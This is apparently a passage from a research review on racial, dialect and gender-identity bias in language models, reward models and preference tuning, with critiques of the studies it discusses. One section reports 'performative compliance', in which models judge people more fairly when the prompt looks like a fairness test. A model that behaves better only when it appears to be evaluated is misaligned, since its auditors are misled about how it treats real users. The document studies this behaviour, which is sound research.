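| Llama 3 70B | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with openly biased statements | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| "Black" paired with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Alignment reduced open bias by 41.5 points but raised the implicit association by 27.3, from 14.1 to 41.4 points above the 50% expected by chance. This is amplification by the usual definition, and it is large. Yahia and colleagues found that racial stereotypes weakened slightly after post-training, but they measured the probability of whole sentences.

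Some of the increase may come from how the two versions answer. Base models follow instructions poorly, so the base model's 49.6% and 64.1% may partly reflect near-random output. Sun and colleagues also had each model always give its most probable output. Under that setting, a slight but consistent tendency towards one pairing produces the same answer almost every time, so 91.4% doesn't measure how strong that tendency is.

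"Alignment" here also covers all of post-training. The experiment cannot separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference tuning, so it doesn't show that human feedback caused the increase.

### Does the model treat "black" as a race or a colour?

Sun and colleagues suspected that the aligned model avoids prejudice when a prompt is clearly about race, but treats "black" in a word list as a colour, so that its training on racial questions has no effect. They tested this inside the smaller Llama 3 8B with activation patching. Activations are the numbers a network computes at each of its layers as it processes a word. The test works in four steps:

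1. Run a word-association prompt and save the activations for "black" and "white" at one layer.
2. Run a second prompt that asks whether a placeholder word refers to race or colour, and record the probability of each answer.
3. Run the second prompt again, with the saved activations in place of the placeholder's own.
4. Measure how far each probability has moved, and repeat for the other layers.

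The race-blind score is the average rise in the probability of "color" minus the average rise in the probability of "race". A positive score means the activations carry more of the colour meaning than the race meaning.

| Word-association prompt | Aligned 8B | Base 8B |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white", no explanation | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| The prompt says to treat them purely as colours | 0.189 | −0.022 |
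| Names such as DeShawn and Jake instead | −0.345 | −0.038 |

In the aligned model, the unexplained words look almost exactly like colours, while the names look like race. Sun and colleagues interpret the base model's scores as awareness of both meanings. However, the base model scores close to zero even for names and for words the prompt defines as colours, so the test may work badly on a model that can't reliably answer the question in step 2. A second technique, in which a model describes its own activations in words, gives Sun and colleagues better support. On the implicit prompts, the aligned model produced 74% fewer descriptions that mentioned race than the base model did.

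### Making the model register race

If the colour reading leaves the model's caution about race unused, strengthening the race reading should reduce the bias. Sun and colleagues saved the activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them while the aligned 8B model processed the implicit prompts. The average rate of biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. For weapons it fell from 90% to 57.5%, for unpleasant adjectives from 100% to 75%, and for guilt from 100% to 82.5%. Insertion worked best in the early layers and did little after layer 18. A plausible reason is that the early layers determine what an ambiguous word means, and later layers build the answer on that meaning.

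This is good evidence that the race reading affects the answers, since the prompt's wording stayed the same. But 71.2% is still well above 50%, so the colour reading explains only part of the association.

They also fine-tuned the 8B model on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" referred to people, which brought the rate down to 42.4%. This result is harder to interpret because the example answers often described discrimination, such as Black and white leaders facing different expectations, so the model may have learned to bring up unfair treatment as well as to recognise race. Agreement with openly biased statements also fell, from 61.1% to 11.5% when they changed only the early layers and to 0.5% when they changed all of them. The 8B model was already aligned when it agreed with 61.1% of these statements, so alignment had not reduced its open bias the way it had in the 70B model. Changing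 every layer also made the model fail to give a clear answer more often, in 16.8% of responses, compared with 0.7% before fine-tuning and 3.7% when they changed only the early layers.

### How much of the result concerns people

The aligned 70B model originally paired "black" with the negative word 91.4% of the time, but two control conditions complicate that result. When told to consider black and white purely as colours, the model made the same pairing at a similar rate, 93.6%. When the prompt used names instead, the model paired those associated with Black Americans with the negative word only 38.5% of the time. This is below the 50% expected by chance, so the model leaned slightly the other way.

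The 91.4% therefore reflects associations with colour words more than associations with Black people. English has many negative uses of "black" that may have nothing to do with race, and revolvers and grenades are often dark objects. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly take it as racial, whatever the intention. This standard for representational harm is reasonable for text that people will read, since "black" next to "criminal" can demean readers even if the model treated it as a colour. A housing applicant's file, however, contains a name, an address and a way of writing. The closest test condition is the one with names, where the aligned model showed no bias against Black people. The 38.5% covers only the aligned model, so it doesn't show whether alignment raised or lowered the figure for people.

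Similar associations appear beyond this pair of words. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an earlier word-association test on language models found significant bias in the expected direction on 15 topics. But pairing words is not a decision like choosing who gets a flat. A model forced to put "black" next to either "grenade" or "walkman" cannot refuse both, and the result does not affect anyone's housing.

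### Dialect in newer models

Dialect is closer to what a real file contains, and later models still show the dialect bias that Hofmann and colleagues found. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, yes-or-no questions about short texts. All 19 judged the writer "hireable" less often when the same self-introduction was in African American English, by 30.5 percentage points on average. In Llama 4 Maverick, the rate fell from 81% to 54%, and the model linked 22% of the dialect texts with prison but none of the standard English ones. Black-associated names, however, slightly raised hireability in all 19 models. Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias around names, which auditors check most often, but not the less visible bias around dialect. That fits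 Hofmann and colleagues' account, but Törnberg tested only finished models, so this explanation of their training remains a guess.

The 30.5 points may overstate the effect in ordinary writing. The test used only 15 introductions, with features of the dialect added throughout, and Hofmann and colleagues found that a higher density of such features strengthens the stereotypes. Each request also mixed texts in both dialects, which may have increased the bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) report this effect in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*.

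Three models rated each tweet in the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. When the models rated tweets one at a time, the standard versions of the tweets generally did better, but most of the differences were small to moderate. Showing both versions together enlarged the differences. In DeepSeek-V3, the average effect grew by 52%. The increase was less consistent in other versions of Llama. A housing office that has a model score each case separately could therefore see a smaller gap than one that has it rank ten statements together, even with the same model and the same applicants.

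Kondapally and colleagues also found that labelling the dialect in the prompt often widened the side-by-side gap, a result they present as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues. But Hofmann and colleagues named Black people, while Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect. A model may have learned to describe Black people favourably without learning to judge text in the dialect fairly.

As a remedy, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give each African American English tweet the same score it had given the standard English version. In side-by-side ratings, the gap between the two dialects narrowed for four traits and widened for eight. Telling the models to be fair reduced the gap in many cases, but the effect depended on the wording and varied from run to run.

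### When a model has to work out who someone is

Dialect signals identity, but it also changes the wording of the text. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) tried to keep everything except the identity cue the same. They gave 14 models 100 everyday dilemmas with two options each. In one, a teacher sees a colleague, who is also a friend, bullying students, and can report it or stay silent. Each prompt describes four people and asks the model to decide what to do if a specific one of them is the person in the dilemma. The prompt either labels everyone's gender and race or religion, or gives a logic puzzle whose only solution reveals these details.

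They compared each decision with the model's choice when it had no information about identity. A change towards the option that benefits the person counts as "in favour", and a change away from it as "against". The net score is the rate in favour minus the rate against. Replacing labels with hard puzzles raised the rate against by 4.4 points on average and the rate in favour by only 0.9. A third version used names and no puzzle. The table gives the net score with labels, averaged over all groups, and the change in points for the other two versions. A minus sign in the last two columns means people fared worse than with labels. The table leaves out one model that refused most of the labelled questions.

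| Model | Net score with labels | Change with a puzzle | Change with names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 8B | −4.9 | −10.6 | −17.4 |
| Ministral 8B | +6.5 | −7.8 | −6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +5.1 | −7.2 | −13.4 |
| Grok 4.1 | +7.4 | −5.9 | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −4.7 | −5.6 | +0.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | +8.6 | −5.1 | −27.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.4 | −4.1 | −5.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +11.4 | −3.2 | −28.9 |
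| Gemma 2 9B | −1.7 | −1.6 | +10.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +4.7 | −1.1 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | +0.8 | +0.4 | +3.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.8 | +2.0 | −25.3 |
| GPT-4o | −3.0 | +4.0 | −4.8 |

Ten of the 13 models became less favourable with a puzzle and three became more favourable. The models solved nearly all the puzzles, so a failure to recognise the group can't easily explain the change, although Sun and colleagues give that explanation for word association. Shafiei and colleagues call the change performative compliance, meaning that the models are fairer when a prompt looks like a fairness test.

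Names are closer than puzzles to what a real file contains, but the pattern with names is much less regular. Eight models became less favourable and five became more favourable, and six of the 13 changed in the opposite direction from their change with a puzzle. Names are also an uncertain cue. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) gives the example of Sameer, which signals a Hindu identity in some communities and a Muslim one in others.

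To test whether solving a puzzle alone alters a model's decisions, Shafiei and colleagues showed six models names alongside an equally hard but irrelevant puzzle about favourite numbers and letters. This puzzle reproduced 85% to 100% of the original change in the three small models, but only 19% in DeepSeek V3.2 and 33% in Gemini 3 Flash. The largest changes in the puzzle column therefore come mostly from solving a puzzle.

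The changes also did little to separate racial groups. With labels, the average net score was +2.8 for white people and +1.9 for Black people. With puzzles, it was −0.1 and −1.4. Both scores fell by about 3 points, and the gap between them grew only from 0.9 to 1.3. The score for Hispanic people fell the most, from −0.1 to −5.1, which widened their gap with white people from 2.9 points to 5.0. The direction of change was most consistent for women, whose scores fell in 11 of 13 models, but with eight groups tested, one result that strong could be due to chance.

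A decision "against" someone isn't always unfair. In 64 of the 100 dilemmas, the person described has done something wrong. The bullying teacher, for example, benefits if the model chooses silence. Some of the 4.4 points may therefore reflect better decisions. But the experiment shows that the form of the cue can change a decision about the same person. A housing office that tests its model with labels such as "Hispanic woman" therefore can't assume the results hold for files that only imply those traits.

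The study by Shafiei and colleagues offers little evidence that feedback training is responsible. They used public documents to rate each model's safety training as low, medium or high, and the models with more safety training changed slightly less. The relationship was weak, and they did not test any of the models before and after feedback training.

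## African American English in reward models

The reward model is an obvious place to look for the step at which a dialect starts to count against its speakers, which can't be found by comparing finished models. It turns raters' choices into the scores that guide later training. Suppose raters see two replies to a housing applicant's question that give the same correct information, one in standard English and the other in African American English. If the raters pick the standard reply 60% of the time, a model that initially used the two replies equally often would, after ideal tuning at a beta of 0.1, use the standard one 98% of the time. Tuning magnified the preference for phone calls in much the same way. This can happen even if the raters don't dislike Black applicants, since some may feel that a public office ought to sound formal.

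A reward model can also mishandle a dialect that is rare in its training data. If nearly every comparison is in standard English, the model has few examples from which to learn the difference between good and bad answers in that dialect. People who write to the assistant in the dialect could then get less reliable help, even if no rater ever marked the dialect down.

Either problem would lower an applicant's priority for a flat only if the reward model scored the label "urgent" differently depending on the dialect of the applicant's statement. The main tests of reward models so far have used general questions and answers, not decisions of this kind.

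### Earlier evidence from toxicity labels

Researchers studying hate speech detection were the first to trace a dialect penalty from raters to a model. In this field, people label posts as offensive or not, and a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) learns from the labels. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined a widely used set of about 25,000 labelled tweets. The more a tweet's vocabulary resembled African American English, the more likely raters were to have called it offensive, with a correlation of 0.42. Among tweets that raters had not called offensive, a classifier trained on these labels flagged as offensive 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in English associated with white Americans.

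Those flags contradict the raters' own labels, so the classifier did more than copy them. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) describe this as a tendency of models to amplify bias in the labels. A full measure of amplification would also have to count the dialect tweets that raters flagged and the classifier missed. They trained a classifier to detect toxic text while discouraging it from relying on signs of the dialect, which substantially reduced the false alarms with little loss of performance.

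Sap and colleagues also tested whether telling raters a tweet's likely dialect changed their ratings. Some raters saw only the tweet, while others also saw its likely dialect and were told to treat it as a clue to the writer's race. Raters judged tweets in African American English offensive to someone in 42.5% of ratings when they saw only the tweet, and in 33.1% when they also saw the dialect. Three quarters of the raters were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

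*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) later reported two experiments on how raters' beliefs and identities relate to their ratings. In the first, 641 people rated the same 15 posts, five of them in African American English. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call the dialect posts racist, but the correlation was only 0.09. In the second, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservative participants found the dialect posts more offensive and more racist. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how they rated the dialect posts. Only about 80 of the 641 people in the first experiment were Black, so it could have missed a small difference.

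The toxicity research makes a dialect penalty in preference data plausible. But judging whether a tweet is offensive is a different task from judging which of two answers is more helpful, so the reward models themselves need testing.

### Seventeen reward models

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 publicly available reward models with roughly 2 to 20 billion weights. They took 1,843 comparisons from RewardBench, a standard test that pairs each request with a better and a worse answer. Software then rewrote the requests and answers in African American English using two sets of rules. One changes grammar, for example by dropping "is", and the other changes spelling to suggest pronunciation.

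On the original texts, the reward models gave the better answer the higher score in 70% to 89% of comparisons. After translation into African American English, this accuracy fell in all 17 models, by 4 percentage points on average and by as much as 7, and the drop was statistically significant in 12. In one example, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher in standard English, but it scored the answer "1234" higher after translation.

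Mire and colleagues then compared the scores of the two versions of each text. They also tested human-written pairs, made up of the 2,019 tweets that Hofmann and colleagues used and 346 texts from other online sources and transcribed speech. The last two rows of the table come from a third test, which kept the request the same and compared the model's scores for replies in standard English and in the dialect. An effect size here is the average difference in scores divided by a measure of their spread. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. A minus sign means the dialect version scored higher.

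| Texts compared | Models favouring standard English | Models favouring the dialect | No significant difference | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers translated by rules | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 to 1.03 |
| Human-written pairs | 6 | 9 | 2 | −0.65 to 0.34 |
| Translated replies to a dialect request | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 to 0.85 |
| Translated replies to a standard request | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0.39 to 0.96 |

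In the third row, every reward model scored standard English replies above dialect replies, even though the requests were in dialect. This preference was almost as strong as it was for requests in standard English. Tuning an assistant on these scores would push it towards standard English however the user writes.

The results for human-written text were mixed. More models favoured African American English than favoured standard English, and the largest effect was also in the dialect's favour. A second analysis used a dialect detector to measure how closely each human-written text resembled African American English. Texts that resembled it more closely tended to score lower in nine of the 17 models and higher in the other eight. Unlike the paired comparison, this analysis is also affected by differences in the texts' subject matter.

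### What the translation rules did to the answers

Some of the translated text is hard to read. For a request to divide 45 by 9, the correct answer became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5." The wrong answer, "22.5", had no words for the rules to change. One reward model mistakenly preferred the wrong answer after translation, but the rules had also made the correct one hard to read by removing the verb before "5". The iPhone example has the same imbalance because the rules respelled much of the refusal and left "1234" alone. Part of the 4-point loss may therefore come from a penalty on strange spelling that falls mostly on longer answers.

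Linguistics students who speak the dialect had rated the output of the spelling rules only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, but 4.69 for preserving meaning. On average, the dialect detector gave the translated answers a 10% probability of being African American English, up from 6% before translation, compared with 39% for the human-written dialect texts. The detector was trained on tweets, so it may score any formal text too low, but the translations clearly weren't close to the human-written texts.

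*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites research in which artificial dialect understated the effects of real dialect on language models. In Mire and colleagues' study, artificial text produced much larger effects than the human-written pairs, but those pairs were an imperfect check because most were tweets rather than an assistant's answers, and the reward models scored them without a request. A fairer test would have speakers of the dialect rewrite the requests and answers in a preference dataset, as Mire and colleagues recommend.

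Their data also contains an overlooked comparison of models before and after preference tuning. Developers had trained five of the 17 models with DPO, and Mire and colleagues scored a text for these models by how much more probable it was under the tuned model than under the reference model. A higher score for the standard version means that tuning moved the odds towards standard English. Tuning did this on average in all five models for the translated answers, but it moved the odds towards the dialect in four of the five for the human-written pairs. Whether tuning amplified a preference for standard English thus depended on which texts they tested. These odds are also for texts the models did not write, and a change in them need not alter what the models themselves write.

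### The "Dialect Tax" study

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) tested ten newer reward models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. The questions came from ReDial, a set of about 1,200 reasoning problems that speakers of African American English had rewritten in the dialect. Yang gave each model the same correct answer twice, once after the standard question and once after the dialect version, and subtracted the second score from the first. Odd spellings from rule-based conversion could not affect these results, because people wrote the dialect versions and the answers stayed the same.

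Eight of the ten models showed a statistically significant gap in scores. Five gave higher scores when the question was in standard English, and three when it was in African American English. Averaged over the models, scores were higher for standard English on programming problems and for African American English on logic and planning problems, with no significant difference on mathematics. No task had an effect size above 0.25. Two reward models from the same developer, built from different versions of one Llama network, had gaps in opposite directions.

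On their face, these results suggest that newer reward models have no consistent dialect penalty, but Yang's test measures something different from Mire and colleagues' tests. Only the differences between scores for answers to the same request affect tuning, so a reward model that scores every answer 0.4 points lower after a dialect question will train the assistant in the same way as one that doesn't. Bradley-Terry training also doesn't fix the overall level of scores for a question, so that level could rise or fall for reasons unrelated to dialect. Dialect would matter only if it changed which answer scores higher. Yang scored only the correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether it did. Mire and colleagues' comparison of replies is closer to what training uses, but it relies on the artificial text.

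Yang also scored single words and word fragments as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Those found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than those found only in standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The effect size was 0.27 across five dialects and 0.24 for African American English. This is evidence against the idea that reward models penalise every word associated with a dialect. However, "lil" and "Calculate" don't mean the same thing, and neither is a sensible answer to the question, so the result is weak evidence of how a reward model would score dialect and standard versions of the same reply.

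### Gaps that arise before preference tuning

The same study found a clearer disadvantage in language models that answer questions. When Yang gave nine models the ReDial problems, the dialect versions reduced accuracy by 3.09 percentage points on average. Random typing errors, odd capital letters and translation into other languages each reduced it by at most 1.23 points. In a separate test, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 88.0% even when it reasoned step by step. Someone asking a benefits question in the dialect would therefore have a slightly higher chance of a wrong answer. These results measure service quality and don't show that a reward model caused the errors.

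Part of the difficulty probably comes from pretraining. Yang tested nine models without post-training, and all of them predicted the dialect text less well than the standard version. On average, they gave each piece of the dialect text a little under 60% of the probability they gave a piece of the standard text. Yang then calculated how training on each text would change a model's weights. The changes for the dialect and standard versions of the same problem had a similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for unrelated problems in standard English. Deleting 15% of the letters from the standard text gave almost the same result, 0.36, so the measure seems to react to unusual spelling in general. Still, preference tuning can't have created the gaps in these models, because they had never received it.

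Preference data may do little to close such gaps. Mire and colleagues ran the dialect detector on the public datasets used to train 13 of their 17 reward models, and the average probability of African American English was between 5% and 8%. They think this scarcity may partly explain the accuracy loss, but they did not test this by adding dialect data.

No one in either study trained an assistant against the reward models and then measured how it treated people. The studies show that reward models can respond to dialect, but not that these responses make a deployed assistant more biased. Testing that would require tuning two copies of one assistant, one with an ordinary reward model and the other with a version corrected for dialect, and then running the same paired tests on both. Developers of commercial models could run this experiment on their own systems, whose reward models outsiders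 generally can't inspect.

### Raters who know the dialect

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap and colleagues suggest recruiting raters who speak African American English or understand that its features are not inherently offensive. Since Black and white participants rated dialect posts similarly, the developer should select raters for their knowledge of the dialect rather than their race. These raters would also need dialect conversations to judge. If every request and answer in the project were in standard English, the reward model would get no training on the dialect.

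Better instructions are cheaper, and the earlier toxicity experiment suggests that they can change human ratings. But many developers also use language models as raters, and the same instructions may not help those models. In the tests by Kondapally and colleagues, naming the dialect tended to widen the gap, and so did showing both versions side by side, which is how preference data usually presents answers.

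### Paired checks of reward scores

A developer can check a reward model for a dialect penalty before using it to train anything. Suppose the correct reply to an applicant scores 2 points in standard English and an incorrect one scores 1. If the model deducts half a point for African American English, the correct reply in that dialect scores 1.5 and still beats the incorrect standard reply. If it deducts 1.5 points, the correct dialect reply scores 0.5 and loses. Training on those scores would push the assistant to favor standard English over correctness.

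Speakers of the dialect could help detect this by rewriting a few hundred requests and both answers to each. The developer would compare all four answers to the same request, then repeat the test with the request in the other dialect. Because an average score for each dialect could hide them, two results are worth reporting separately: how often the correct answer scores higher, and how many points an answer loses for being in the dialect when two answers are equally good.

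Neither Mire and colleagues nor Yang tried to correct a reward model. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tests a remedy that works on the finished language model. The researchers gave six models the first part of a tweet in the dialect and asked them to choose between a standard and a dialect continuation. The models chose the dialect 30% to 44% of the time. The researchers then calculated the average difference between the models' internal activations for dialect and standard text, and added it to the activations as the models ran. This raised the rate to between 50% and 66%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it by only 6 to 12 percentage points.

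Three native speakers also compared continuations generated by the models and weren't told which came from the altered version. They judged the altered version's continuation a better match for the dialect in 73.0% of cases and the original's better in 9.8%. They flagged 5.1% of the altered version's continuations as exaggerated, compared with 35.2% of the original's. The speakers belonged to the research team, so outside judges still need to evaluate the method. The method also leaves the reward model unchanged, and matching someone's dialect doesn't guarantee a fair decision about them.

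### Which English should the assistant write?

A preference for standard replies is not always bias. The housing office may have good reason to send every applicant the same standard letter, provided the assistant understands them all equally well. But understanding some applicants poorly is not justified, because it gives them worse service for the way they write.

Studies of speakers' preferences do not settle whether a chatbot should use African American English. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites others in which Black users found unrequested corrections of their language hurtful and wanted to decide for themselves when a model uses the dialect. These findings are compatible, because a person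 may want a public office to write formally and still object when software rewrites their own words.

For the housing office, that suggests treating replies and edits differently. The assistant could reply in plain standard English unless the applicant asks for something else. When it helps an applicant write a statement, it could fix typing errors, leave the dialect alone, and offer a standard version only on request. A single reward score for "good writing" can't represent both tasks, so the developer would need to tell raters which task they are judging.

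## Preference tuning and transgender and non-binary people

Sun and colleagues could not tell whether supervised fine-tuning or preference tuning had strengthened the association they found. Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues examined the two steps separately in *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (2025). They studied how models portray transgender people, whose gender differs from the sex recorded at birth, and non-binary people, who are not exclusively men or women. The term gender-diverse covers both groups and related identities such as genderfluid.

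Developers have rarely tested for bias against transgender and non-binary people. Ovalle and colleagues read the public documentation of 15 leading model families from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3. The reported bias benchmarks dealt mainly with differences between men and women, and only the documentation for the Claude models described a check for bias in preferences.

### Four versions of four models

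The experiment used two sizes of Pythia and two of Llama, all older open models. Each came in four versions: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning only, one with DPO only (preference tuning without a separate reward model), and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. Every DPO run used the same three preference datasets and a beta of 0.1.

The prompts came from TANGO, a dataset introduced in *I'm fully who I am* (2023) to test how models respond when a person discloses a gender identity. Ovalle and colleagues combined 100 names, 50 identities and 18 forms of disclosure into 90,000 openings, such as "Alex is genderfluid and" or "Alex came out as genderfluid and". Each model continued every opening five times. An automatic classifier then labelled each continuation as positive, neutral or negative towards the person. The measure is the difference between two percentages:

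gap = % negative for gender-diverse identities − % negative for binary identities

The binary identities are man, woman, boy and girl, and the other 46 are gender-diverse. The table gives the gap in percentage points.

| Model | Base | Fine-tuned | DPO only | Fine-tuned, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
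| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

All four base models portrayed gender-diverse people more negatively. Ovalle and colleagues report that DPO alone narrowed the gap significantly in three of the four. That holds for the two Pythia models, but Llama 7B's gap fell by only 0.2 points, and its confidence intervals before and after DPO overlap almost entirely. In Llama 13B, DPO alone widened the gap by 5.6 points.

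Fine-tuning followed by DPO, the usual order, widened the gap in three models and left it unchanged in Pythia 2.8B. Preference tuning's share of the increase varied by model. In Llama 13B, fine-tuning accounted for 8.4 of the 9.2 points of amplification. In Llama 7B the two steps contributed about equally, and in Pythia 6.9B most of the increase came with DPO.

### Hardship or hostility

The classifier's labels are hard to interpret from the percentages alone. Ovalle and colleagues read a sample of continuations that changed from neutral in the base model to much more negative after tuning. The most common themes were social rejection, hardship and sexual content. One opening described someone called Gentle as an out and proud bigender person. The base version of Llama 13B continued by describing a slow but important transition. After DPO, the model wrote that Gentle was living a lie and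 feared being fired, and the classifier's estimate that the text was negative rose from 5% to over 90%.

"Living a lie" is demeaning, but fear of dismissal is a real experience for many transgender people, and a sympathetic writer might mention it too. A model that portrays most transgender lives as tragic still does representational harm, but the gap can't distinguish tragic portrayals from contemptuous ones. These portrayals could also have opposite effects on a housing decision. If the office's model associates being transgender with rejection by family, it might mark more transgender applicants "urgent", while a model that associates it with dishonesty might mark fewer.

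The classifier may also react to the identity words themselves. This error would appear at every stage, so it would inflate all the gaps more than the differences between them. A shift towards stories of hardship would affect those differences, so it is a more serious problem for the experiment. Some binary prompts in the comparison group may describe transgender people, since "Alex came out as a man" suggests a transgender man. This would make the gap look smaller than it is.

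Every version continued the same openings, which avoids a problem in the study by Gadhia and colleagues, who had to word their prompts differently for base and later models. But each version was trained only once, so the confidence intervals don't cover variation between random seeds. The results are good evidence that these training steps can change the gap in either direction, but weak evidence about any current assistant.

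### Why the reference model matters

DPO with the same data narrowed the gap in Pythia 6.9B when training started from the base model, but widened it when training started from the fine-tuned model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows that even ideal tuning only multiplies the reference model's odds between two answers by the raters' odds raised to the power of 1/beta.

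Suppose the reference model assigns a demeaning continuation 100 times the probability of a respectful one, and 60% of raters prefer the respectful one. At a beta of 0.1, preference tuning turns the raters' odds of 1.5 to 1 into a factor of about 58 in favor of the respectful continuation. The demeaning continuation is still 1.7 times as probable as the respectful one.

In practice, preference tuning corrects less than it ideally would. Chen and colleagues tested several preference-tuned models on common datasets, and most gave the preferred answer the higher probability in fewer than 60% of comparisons. They also found that DPO rarely reversed the reference model's ranking of two answers. Length partly explains the low scores, since preferred answers tend to be longer and longer texts have lower total probabilities. Even with an adjustment for length, four models scored only 53% or 54% on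 one dataset.

Using a separate reward model doesn't remove the influence of pretraining, because developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model too. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical comparisons. When asked for the greatest thing ever, the Llama versions ranked words about freedom and achievement higher than the Gemma versions did, and the Gemma versions favoured words about love and friendship. The difference shrank early in training but remained after 77,000 comparisons, and reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 or more. The experiment did not test stereotypes about gender-diverse people, but it shows that raters' choices don't fully overwrite what a model learned earlier.

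Llama 13B's base version, however, had the smallest gap of the four, and DPO starting from that version more than doubled it. The model can't have inherited that increase, so something in the preference data or the training must have added to the gap.

### What "chosen" answers may teach

Ovalle and colleagues searched the three preference datasets for words such as "transgender" and "non-binary" and found 1,305 examples. Most came from Reddit discussions, including arguments about transgender athletes. Another 250 came from HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. In one of its conversations, a user asks for insults for transgender people and the assistant eventually lists slurs.

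Some of this material is included to teach refusal, which a model can learn from a pair of answers, one that refuses and one that complies. But when developers reuse a preference dataset for supervised fine-tuning, they train only on the "chosen" answers, so the model gets no examples marked as bad. Ovalle and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model may then reproduce harmful content from the chosen answers, and that DPO strengthens what it has learned.

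An earlier experiment indirectly supports this idea. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a small model on only the chosen answers in HH-RLHF and found that the rejected answers became more probable along with the chosen ones. Fine-tuning rewards the model for predicting the words of the chosen answer but doesn't directly penalize the rejected one, so it makes the whole style of the dataset more probable. However, the experiment measured all rejected answers, not specifically those about gender.

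Training a model on rejected answers may teach it to avoid mentioning a group, when the aim was to teach it not to insult that group. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), two reward models gave very low scores to words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", even as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. This is probably because these words often appear in rejected answers.

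Ovalle and colleagues did not test their hypothesis. One way to test it would be to fine-tune two copies of Llama 13B, one with the 1,305 examples and one without, then train both with DPO and run them on the 90,000 prompts.

### Reading a reward from probabilities

DPO implies a reward for every answer, although it produces no separate reward model to inspect. This reward rises with the ratio of the answer's probability under the tuned model to its probability under the reference model.

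Ovalle and colleagues calculated these rewards for statements from *WinoQueer* (2023), a benchmark based on a large survey of LGBTQ+ people about the prejudice they face. The statements come in 15,600 pairs, with the same stigmatising claim made about two groups. For example, a statement that transgender people are unfit for professional work is paired with the same claim about cisgender (non-transgender) people. The selection rate is how often the statement about the gender-diverse group had the higher reward. A model with no preference would score 50%.

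| Model | DPO only | Fine-tuned, then DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 57.7% | 50.7% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 71.6% | 61.0% |
| Llama 7B | 83.5% | 77.7% |
| Llama 13B | 74.4% | 91.5% |

Seven of the eight rates are significantly above 50%, so in those models tuning usually moved the odds towards the claim about gender-diverse people. This is a form of amplification, but the rate counts only the direction of each change, not its size. It also doesn't show which claim the model is more likely to write. Suppose the reference model gives the claim about transgender people a probability of 10 in a million and the claim about cisgender people 1 in a million, and tuning raises these to 11 and 3. The claim about cisgender people gets the higher reward because its probability has tripled, but the model is still more than three times as likely to write the claim about transgender people.

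The selection rates also don't match the results from generated text. DPO alone narrowed Pythia 6.9B's gap in negative portrayals, but its selection rate was 71.6%. Adding fine-tuning before DPO produced a larger gap in the text of all four models but a lower selection rate in three of them. The two columns of the table use different reference models, which may explain some of the mismatch. Christian and colleagues point out that ratios can also exaggerate changes in text that neither version of a model would ever produce. They multiply each ratio's logarithm by the answer's average probability under the two models, so that a change counts only if it could affect what users see. Ovalle and colleagues used the unweighted ratio on sentences that an assistant would seldom produce.

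One test for inherited bias is whether the reference model's own leanings predict which statement earns the higher reward. Correlations were weakly positive in the Llama models, from 0.08 to 0.21, and close to zero or negative in the Pythia models, reaching −0.37. Even a correlation of 0.21 accounts for only about 4% of the variation, so the generated text is stronger evidence of the reference model's role.

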